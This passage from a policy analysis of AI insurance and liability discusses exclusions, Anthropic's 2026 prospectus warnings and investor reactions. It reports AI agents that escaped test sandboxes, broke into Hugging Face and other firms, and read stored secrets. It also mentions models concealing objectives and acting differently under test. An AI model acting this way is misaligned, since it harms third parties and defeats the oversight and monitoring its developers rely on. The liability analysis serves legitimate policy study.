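The rule also annoyed some syndicates, which thought it put them at a disadvantage against insurers outside Lloyd's that didn't have to follow it, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). An insurer that narrows its cover alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers can therefore face the same competitive pressure to take risks as the companies they are supposed to restrain.

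### Paying for disasters and preventing them

Insurers have withdrawn cover for reactors, pollution, terrorism and state-backed cyberattacks, and some have begun to exclude AI. The earlier risks came from very different sources, but in each case insurers feared large losses they couldn't estimate well. Terrorism and the NotPetya cyberattack also showed that one event could cause many claims at once. So the argument that insurers will avoid catastrophic AI risk doesn't depend on AI being new.

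Withdrawal can also be temporary. Terrorism cover returned once the government took on most of the extreme losses. Cyber insurance kept growing while insurers excluded some of the worst attacks, and Turk described it in 2024 as a rapidly growing part of the market. The think tank FDD (2026) calls for a separate federal scheme for cyber risk, arguing that the terrorism programme doesn't suit it because terrorism is probably only a fraction of what companies want to insure against.

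There is much less reason to think that either arrangement made attacks rarer or less harmful. TRIA leaves insurers with a deductible and 20% of the losses above it, so they have some reason to charge more to insure a poorly protected building. But insurers get the federal layer free, however careless their customers are. Better security at one building may also send terrorists to another. The absence of claims could be due to policing, intelligence work or luck, so it doesn't show that either arrangement reduced the risk.

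The Lloyd's rule mainly changes who pays. A company without cover for state-backed attacks has more reason to back up its data and divide its network into sections, which could limit the damage. But Merck could not have fixed the weakness at the company behind M.E.Doc, and Merck's insurers had no contract with that company that would let them demand better security. Terrorism and cyber insurers usually cover the targets of attacks. A frontier AI company's liability insurer would have more influence because its customer would be the company creating the risk.

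Insurers have reduced other risks. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a project that used pooled malpractice claims data to improve medical practice also helped to cut deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. Electrical faults and medical mistakes happen often, mostly one at a time, and an investigator can usually work out what went wrong. No terrorist attack large enough to trigger TRIA has occurred since 2002, so insurers have had no new ones to study, and attackers can change their methods once defenders have learned from the last attack.

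## Frontier AI companies: insurers' exclusions and Anthropic's warning to investors

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent cover, as much cyber risk was before NotPetya. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, this risk falls mainly under cyber, professional and general liability policies whose premiums don't account for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. If an accountant's agent files the wrong tax return, the accountant's professional liability policy may well pay.

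Insurers may be too confident that their customers manage AI risk well. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results are only loosely comparable.

### Exclusions and early AI policies

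Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI.

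A few specialists sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, insures businesses against mistakes by AI agents. These early policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards. Many of its contributors work for insurers, brokers or Trout's company and would profit from such a market.

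The companies that develop AI models have little insurance of their own. OpenAI arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers as a whole did not yet have enough capacity for model providers and could not afford a single mistake by a provider that led to many claims at once.

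Coverage of $300 million is not much for a new industry. The first nuclear insurance pools offered $60 million per reactor in the 1950s, or nearly $700 million in today's money.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) treats the lack of cover mainly as an obstacle for businesses that want to use AI. Allen notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and proposes four policies to help build an AI insurance market. The first is a database of AI incidents at NIST, the American standards agency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes a NIST database, with voluntary and anonymous reports like those that pilots send to NASA. It would also require companies to disclose severe incidents. Either database would help insurers price common mistakes but could not hold records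 of a catastrophe that has not happened.

A lack of insurance can itself act as market feedback, because a business that can't insure an AI agent has a reason to use it less or to demand a more reliable one. In one survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. But business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so any slowing effect was weak. This pressure also comes from customers who worry about their own losses, so it gives developers little reason to protect third parties.

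### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to the filing as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

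A warning like this is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. American law requires companies to describe the material risks to their business. Investors can sue over a serious omission, but they will struggle to claim that a company hid a danger it disclosed. Lawyers would therefore rather list too many risks than too few, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. The quoted warnings also don't include a probability.

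Anthropic's filing directly named the danger to humanity, though lawyers could have left extinction out or made it hard to find. Before the filing, The State of AI, an industry newsletter, expected the company to describe the danger as more conventional risks, such as regulation, liability and damage to its reputation. The filing listed those risks too. The warning fits what Anthropic's leaders had said in public for years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

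Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing understates the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems (difficulties in making models pursue the goals people intend) as routine. On this reading, Anthropic wanted investors to see a fairly normal company with a grand mission. The complaint is at least consistent with Amodei's figures, since a 10% chance of human extinction would make most of the other risk factors look trivial.

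The statement about insurance is much easier to check than the one about extinction. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which they also need for hurricanes and fires. A $10 trillion loss would be about nine times as large. Insurers have no obvious reason to dispute the statement about insurance, and the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*).

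Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and its insurers paid only part of that, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI insurance. Anthropic has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain claims against them.

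Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says that, as a result, it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. This warning may matter more to an insurer than the more dramatic ones, because an insurer's inspector will rarely know more about a model than the people who trained it.

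### Did investors price the warning?

The offering went ahead less than four weeks later. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares rose by as much as 34% on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed up 17% at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 4 December they were at about $124, after seven daily gains in a row, according to the Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 (2026, *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高*).

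Meanwhile other AI shares were falling sharply. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq Composite index lost 17.9%, according to a chart in Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The reasons that investors and journalists gave were commercial:

- Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, listed worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres.
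- Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, which The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* expected to limit the price of the offering.
- Anthropic had also signed enormous contracts for computing power that it could not cancel. The $81.3 billion would pay for about a year of computing, according to Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*.
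- An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed to cheap open-source models from Nvidia, which could push down the prices that Anthropic charges.

None of these is a fear that AI will kill people. The pattern of losses also fits the commercial explanation. On 25 November, shares of AI infrastructure suppliers fell again while Anthropic's rose (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Investors suddenly afraid of advanced AI would probably have sold their shares in Anthropic, which develops it. However, explanations of share prices after the fact are often little better than guesses, and the pattern might look different two days earlier or later.

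Share prices can't really show whether investors ignored the warning. Anthropic had no traded shares on the day it published the prospectus, so an event study like those on car recalls is impossible. The warning also contained little news for anyone who had heard Amodei speak. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract buyers. The State of AI observed that talk of doom had been good for Anthropic.

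Even if investors discounted Anthropic's shares for catastrophic risk, the discount could be too small to see. If they thought there was a 1% chance that an AI disaster would bankrupt Anthropic but leave the rest of the economy intact, the shares should be about 1% cheaper than otherwise. The price can move much more than that within a day. On 3 December it was up 9% at one point, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

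Investors can't escape the risk of human extinction by selling their shares in an AI company. If everyone dies, shares in a supermarket chain are as useless as shares in Anthropic. An investor who thinks this has a 10% probability should value both 10% less, which leaves their relative price unchanged. Such a belief might make people save less and spend more, but even investors who fully believed Anthropic's warning might have no reason to avoid its shares in particular.

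Shareholders also have little power to change how Anthropic behaves. Its founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This arrangement may protect decisions that cost money, such as delaying a model for more safety tests, but it equally protects managers whom shareholders consider reckless. Investors can still sell their shares, and Anthropic warned them that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Customers may also notice a delay long before they notice a safety problem, as with Boeing and the A320neo.

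### When an insurer can act as a regulator

If investors can't discipline AI companies, perhaps insurers can. Trout begins with a long-running disagreement among legal scholars over whether insurers reduce risk. Some cite insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others cite insurers that charged too little to win business, or that helped clients avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Both happen, so Trout tries to work out when to expect each.

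Insurance has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts to avoid claims outweigh moral hazard, the carelessness that being insured encourages. An insurer can't improve on the precautions of a company that already takes the right amount of care, so Trout first looks for reasons why a company would be careless without insurance.

Besides overconfidence and the race for market share, Trout finds two more reasons why frontier AI companies may invest too little in safety. Safety research is expensive up front, and competitors can copy the results. An AI accident like Three Mile Island would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part of the harm.

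Whether an insurer would correct any of this depends on the type of risk, the client, the insurer and the insurance market. Trout thinks a law requiring developers to buy broad but shallow insurance would be a poor choice, because the insurance would mostly cover routine mistakes, which customers already press developers to fix. Trout prefers narrow, deep cover, with high limits for catastrophes alone.

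An insurer with a small policy limit, like a judgment-proof company, has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it would have to pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster large enough to use up a developer's whole policy. With a limit of $300 million, the insurer expects to pay $3 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster, however many people it would kill. With a limit of $20 billion, it could justify spending up to $200 million a year.

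Even the higher budget would achieve little if the insurer's inspectors couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Reactor inspectors can draw on decades of engineering experience, while AI inspectors would have to rely partly on tests that developers are still inventing, and on a developer's willingness to give them access.

### Could a leading company pay $20 billion?

In 2025 Trout could not tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI would survive a $20 billion judgment. A year later Anthropic clearly could, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which added $81 billion. Anthropic reported losses of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes most of the first-half loss to an accounting change in the value of notes that investors held. Cash flow in those six months was positive.

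The table compares several sums with a $20 billion judgment and with the $10 trillion loss from the earlier hypothetical case. OpenAI's valuation comes from The State of AI.

| | Amount | Compared with $20bn | Share of a $10tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI cover | $0.3bn | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| Anthropic's cash before its listing | $131bn | 6.6 times | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's valuation, mid-2026 | $852bn | 43 times | 8.5% |
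| Spare capital of American property and casualty insurers | $1.1tn | 55 times | 11% |
| Anthropic's market value, 3 December 2026 | $1.57tn to $2.2tn | 79 to 110 times | 16% to 22% |

The range in the last row comes from two reports published the same day. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), in *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, gave the lower figure, and ABC Bourse gave the higher one. The prices they quote imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares respectively, so they probably counted different classes of stock. On either count, Anthropic is worth more than all the spare capital of the American insurers who might be asked to cover it.

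Limited assets are no longer a good reason to expect Anthropic to be careless about a $20 billion loss, but they still are for a $10 trillion loss. Under Shavell's model, a company worth $2.2 trillion ignores more than three quarters of that harm. The second safety measure in the earlier example cost $10 billion and was worth $40 billion to society. It would be worth at most $8.8 billion to Anthropic's owners, so they would still refuse it.

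An AI company's market value measures what its owners could lose, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Most of that value comes from the future profits investors hope for, and it could vanish on the day of a disaster. BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill partly by selling unrelated assets, but an AI company's most valuable asset is its model, which might be illegal to use after a catastrophe.

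Victims would also have to compete with suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) puts its infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. Suppose a disaster did $200 billion of harm and ended Anthropic's revenue while it had $200 billion in cash. If suppliers claimed $800 billion and ranked equally with victims in bankruptcy, everyone would receive 20 cents on the dollar. Suppliers could resell much of the computing power, so their claims would probably be smaller. But Anthropic could still be unable to pay a large judgment after such a disaster, even if it could have paid the same judgment in an ordinary year.

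### A loss record that goes out of date

The lack of past catastrophes to price from does not by itself make AI uninsurable, though many people think it does. Insurers covered nuclear reactors without any record of meltdowns, and Allen's figure of 20 years for cyber insurance suggests that a missing record slows a market's development rather than preventing it.

A better version of the argument is that insurers' record of AI losses will never become much use. Insurers usually start by offering a little cover and sell more as they learn about the risk from claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* doubts that this will work for AI, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. An insurer pricing a policy from last year's claims would be using data about agents that could handle only much shorter tasks.

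The claims have changed just as quickly. In 2022 a typical serious incident was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Insurers can now study another kind of incident, the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, but the systems involved will soon be obsolete.

Terrorists and hackers also change their methods, but AI changes much faster. AI developers replace their leading models within months, whereas a factory could keep making the same lamp for years after Underwriters Laboratories had tested it, and a reactor may run for decades with much the same design.

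The proposed solution is to price policies from test results instead of claims. An insurer would measure how often an agent makes mistakes and how often attacks on it succeed, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a client's network. This is sensible for ordinary errors, because an agent that often deletes the wrong file in tests will probably do so in real use.

Inspection is less convincing for the worst cases, because a model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. A missing loss record is an ordinary problem for insurers, but inspection, the usual substitute, may work unusually badly on AI. That part of the argument depends on AI being new.

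### When copies of one model fail together

The other common argument that AI risk is new is that many policyholders use copies of the same model, so losses will hit them at once. Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If they had equal shares, a fault in one provider's model could reach more than a quarter of all deployments.

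This kind of problem also predates AI. NotPetya spread through one accounting program, and every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software. But AI may make the problem larger, because businesses use the same model for many different jobs. A fault in MCAS could only crash aeroplanes, while a fault in a general-purpose model might produce bad code at a bank, bad advice at a law firm and bad orders at a factory, leading to claims under cyber, professional and property policies that an insurer had treated as separate risks.

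A developer that runs a shared model on its own servers can correct or withdraw every copy at once, while the maker of a shared machine part has to wait for thousands of customers to install a repair. But if customers depend on the model, withdrawing it would interrupt their businesses and cause another wave of claims.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did after the 11 September attacks. Its remedies for the most extreme losses include a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. For now, though, it suggests that insurers consider excluding losses caused by a failure at the company that supplied the underlying model.

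That exclusion would keep insurers solvent, and it could improve incentives by leaving the loss with the company best able to prevent it. But incentives would improve only if customers could recover their losses from the developer. If 10,000 businesses each lost $1 million to the same fault, and their contracts let them claim it back, the developer would owe $10 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but a developer with only $300 million of insurance to draw on would pay 3% of it.

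## The AI agents that broke into other companies in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The damage was small enough for any of the three to pay for, so the incidents show how liability and market feedback affect frontier AI companies when they can afford to cover the harm they cause.

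### What the companies disclosed

All three companies were testing how well their models could hack. The agents should have attacked only practice targets, but some reached the internet and attacked real ones. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was running the agent. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to break into another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

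The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet. A letter to Meta from the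 Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the three companies' breaches as the first publicly confirmed attacks that frontier models had launched on their own.

Older cases became public afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that in September the European Commission was looking into an allegation that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken control of a German website in May.

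### A victim that did not want to sue

Tort liability normally starts when a victim sues. Hugging Face was in an unusually good position to sue because it had records of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and a public admission from OpenAI. But when CNN asked Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, about legal action, he replied, "We don't want to". *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that a start-up of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will for a lawsuit. Delangue called OpenAI a good partner, but also called the attack a crime and said the law should hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

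Instead, he asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in late July. The article points out that nothing forced OpenAI to agree, and that paying would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. Tort liability is meant to set that price, but a court can do so only if somebody sues. OpenAI could easily have paid, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem doesn't explain the outcome.

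Other victims did not know they had a claim. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If victims discovered only one in four break-ins and recovered all their losses from those, the company responsible would pay for only a quarter of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

Disclosure solves this problem, but it also invites lawsuits and investigations, so a company that cares only about its costs might prefer to keep quiet. California's frontier AI law would not have stopped it from doing so. KQED reports that the law requires developers to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. As of July, Google DeepMind, xAI and several other developers had disclosed no similar failures, and outsiders had no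 way to check whether they had had any.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone's computer system without permission. Its complaint also alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

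LASST wants a court order that bars OpenAI and the agents it builds from entering other people's systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is not asking for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes that such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that it has already acted on the incident and that the suit is "completely without merit".

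Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so LASST has to show that it has a right to sue. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. A court could easily find that a weaker reason to sue than a break-in to LASST's own servers. If LASST won, OpenAI would owe it no compensation, but a further break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court.

### Who did the hacking?

Some people worry that when an AI system acts on its own, nobody will be legally responsible for what it does. They see this as a new problem because an older hazard, such as a chemical tank, can leak but can't choose a target.

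Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this rule, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes.

The rule removes one defence, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer-crime law requires. LASST alleges that employees or officers knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it. OpenAI could answer that nobody there knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. California's rule doesn't forbid that defence, which is different from blaming the agents. The rule also covers harm "to the plaintiff", which for LASST means diverted staff time and money, not stolen data.

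Federal computer-crime law has no such rule on AI. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note for a law firm's clients, points out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The closest precedent it cites is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. But Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test.

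Cohen and colleagues think a claimant could still argue that OpenAI was reckless, because it switched off safeguards on a capable hacking model that had some connection to the outside world. They advise companies to write down the reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. A company that follows this advice may think harder before it runs a dangerous test, or it may only keep better records.

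Commentators have also argued about whether rogue AI or human error caused the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI owes more if the agents escaped on their own, because the whole field then has a new problem to pay for. In court, OpenAI might owe more if the cause was human error, since a victim who can point to a careless engineer has an easier case. Cohen and colleagues think either account could support liability.

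The Anthropic incidents fit the human-error account better. Anthropic had told its models to break into a practice target and had said they had no internet access, so they mostly took the real companies for part of the exercise. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. A developer has a poor excuse when its agent follows instructions but attacks the wrong company. A court might have to divide damages between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, but courts routinely do this for companies and their contractors.

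The claim that autonomy leaves no one responsible looks weak when a company runs its own agents on its own computers. It is stronger when several companies are involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a business that builds an agent on a freely available model and runs it on a rented cloud service. If that agent harms another company, the model's developer, the cloud provider and the business could each blame the others. The claim is strongest when nobody can trace the agent to its operator. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail, but it learned whose agents were involved only because OpenAI investigated its own systems and told Hugging Face.

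### Could a victim prove negligence?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove that a company's testing, monitoring or safeguards fell short of reasonable care, a standard the industry is still working out. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

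In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine through old shafts. The mill owner had not known that the shafts led there, but the House of Lords made him pay because someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land must answer for the damage if it escapes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir to OpenAI's test environment. But English courts now apply the rule narrowly, and according to the blog, most victims of escaped agents would probably have to rely on negligence or on claims for interference with their property.

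The blog also suggests that a company may not be negligent the first time its agents escape, if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, but would struggle to use that excuse again. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler likewise told clients after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Negligence law may therefore work reasonably well for accidents that repeat, but a rule that excuses the first serious accident would be useless against a catastrophe that can happen only once.

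OpenAI might not be able to use that excuse, because it had warnings. One of its teams saw agents going online without permission in late May, weeks before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says that they "should have", wording that would be more useful to a victim's lawyer.

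OpenAI also did not monitor its models' written reasoning in these tests, a precaution it already took in much of its other work. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would be strong evidence of negligence if the monitoring was affordable and practical at the time.

OpenAI could say in its defence that no one had seen all the warnings together. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what another team had seen in May. Large companies often fail to act in time on what some of their staff know, as Boeing did after the first 737 MAX crash, so this problem is not specific to AI.

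A victim also might not have to explain what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in the same Axios article that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

New European rules will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the rules help only consumers, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

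### Governments step in

Government lawyers acted faster than private ones. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, and more than a dozen states asked the company to preserve documents. These states can act under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws without waiting for Hugging Face to sue.

The European Commission could impose much larger costs. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

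The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or six times what Delangue asked for. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can punish a company only for a dangerous product, even though a new model's worst behaviour may first appear in an experiment.

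### What the companies changed

Customers had little reason to punish OpenAI, because the company said the incident did not affect their data or interrupt its products. Investors did not seem to hold the break-ins against Anthropic for long either, since its record share sale came less than four months after it disclosed them. Some investors may have thought better of Anthropic because it had gone looking for the problem.

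Even so, both companies changed how they work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, promised closer monitoring of tests and outside contractors, and began talks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about an independent review. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, which came out later in the year.

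In June, the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI now requires monitoring during the kind of tests that went wrong. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI made these expensive changes a month before LASST sued. Fear of future lawsuits may have contributed, as may government pressure and embarrassment. OpenAI itself attributes the changes to the incident and to Astra's abilities. It also had a selfish reason to improve security, because its agents had taken over part of its own network and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, on its internal systems. OpenAI might not have reacted so strongly if the agents had harmed only outsiders.

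### The suits over chatbots and suicide

Families have been much more willing than Hugging Face to take AI companies to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

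In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what it calls disregard for the risk to human life. Personal liability would matter to a manager who expects to leave before a rare disaster happens, although no individual could pay for the damage from a very large one.

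The companies changed their products while these cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

The chatbot cases are in most ways better suited to lawsuits than the break-ins. A bereaved family knows it has suffered a terrible loss, and saved conversations show which product was involved and what it wrote. A death can justify large damages, and parents may want a public hearing more than a good relationship with the company. But causation is hard to prove, because a suicide can have many causes and the company will point to the others. Hugging Face did not face this difficulty, since nobody disputes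 that OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, but its losses were modest and it preferred to negotiate.

Both kinds of case give companies a reason to prevent the kinds of harm that have already happened. But a company could settle every chatbot suit and add parental controls without making its agents any less likely to escape a test. And if a court awarded Hugging Face its actual losses, the damages would not reflect how much worse the same failure might have been with a more capable model. Some reformers want to scale damages to that larger risk.

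### Amodei's "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies can also learn from good examples. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which "market-like forces" lead competitors to copy a company's responsible practices.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and journalists.

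Unlike lawsuits, this form of market feedback does not need a victim. An engineer can refuse a job at a careless company before anything goes wrong, so in principle the pressure could work even against a one-shot loss. However, the engineer has to be able to tell that the company is careless. Job candidates can find out whether a company publishes safety reports, but few could have known in June that OpenAI was ignoring an alert.

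Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he runs Anthropic, the company that looks best in this account. The events of July partly support him. Anthropic reviewed its tests because OpenAI had disclosed a failure, then urged other developers to do the same, and Meta's disclosure came six days later. However, the sequence began with an accident that Hugging Face had already made public, not with a company choosing to set an example.

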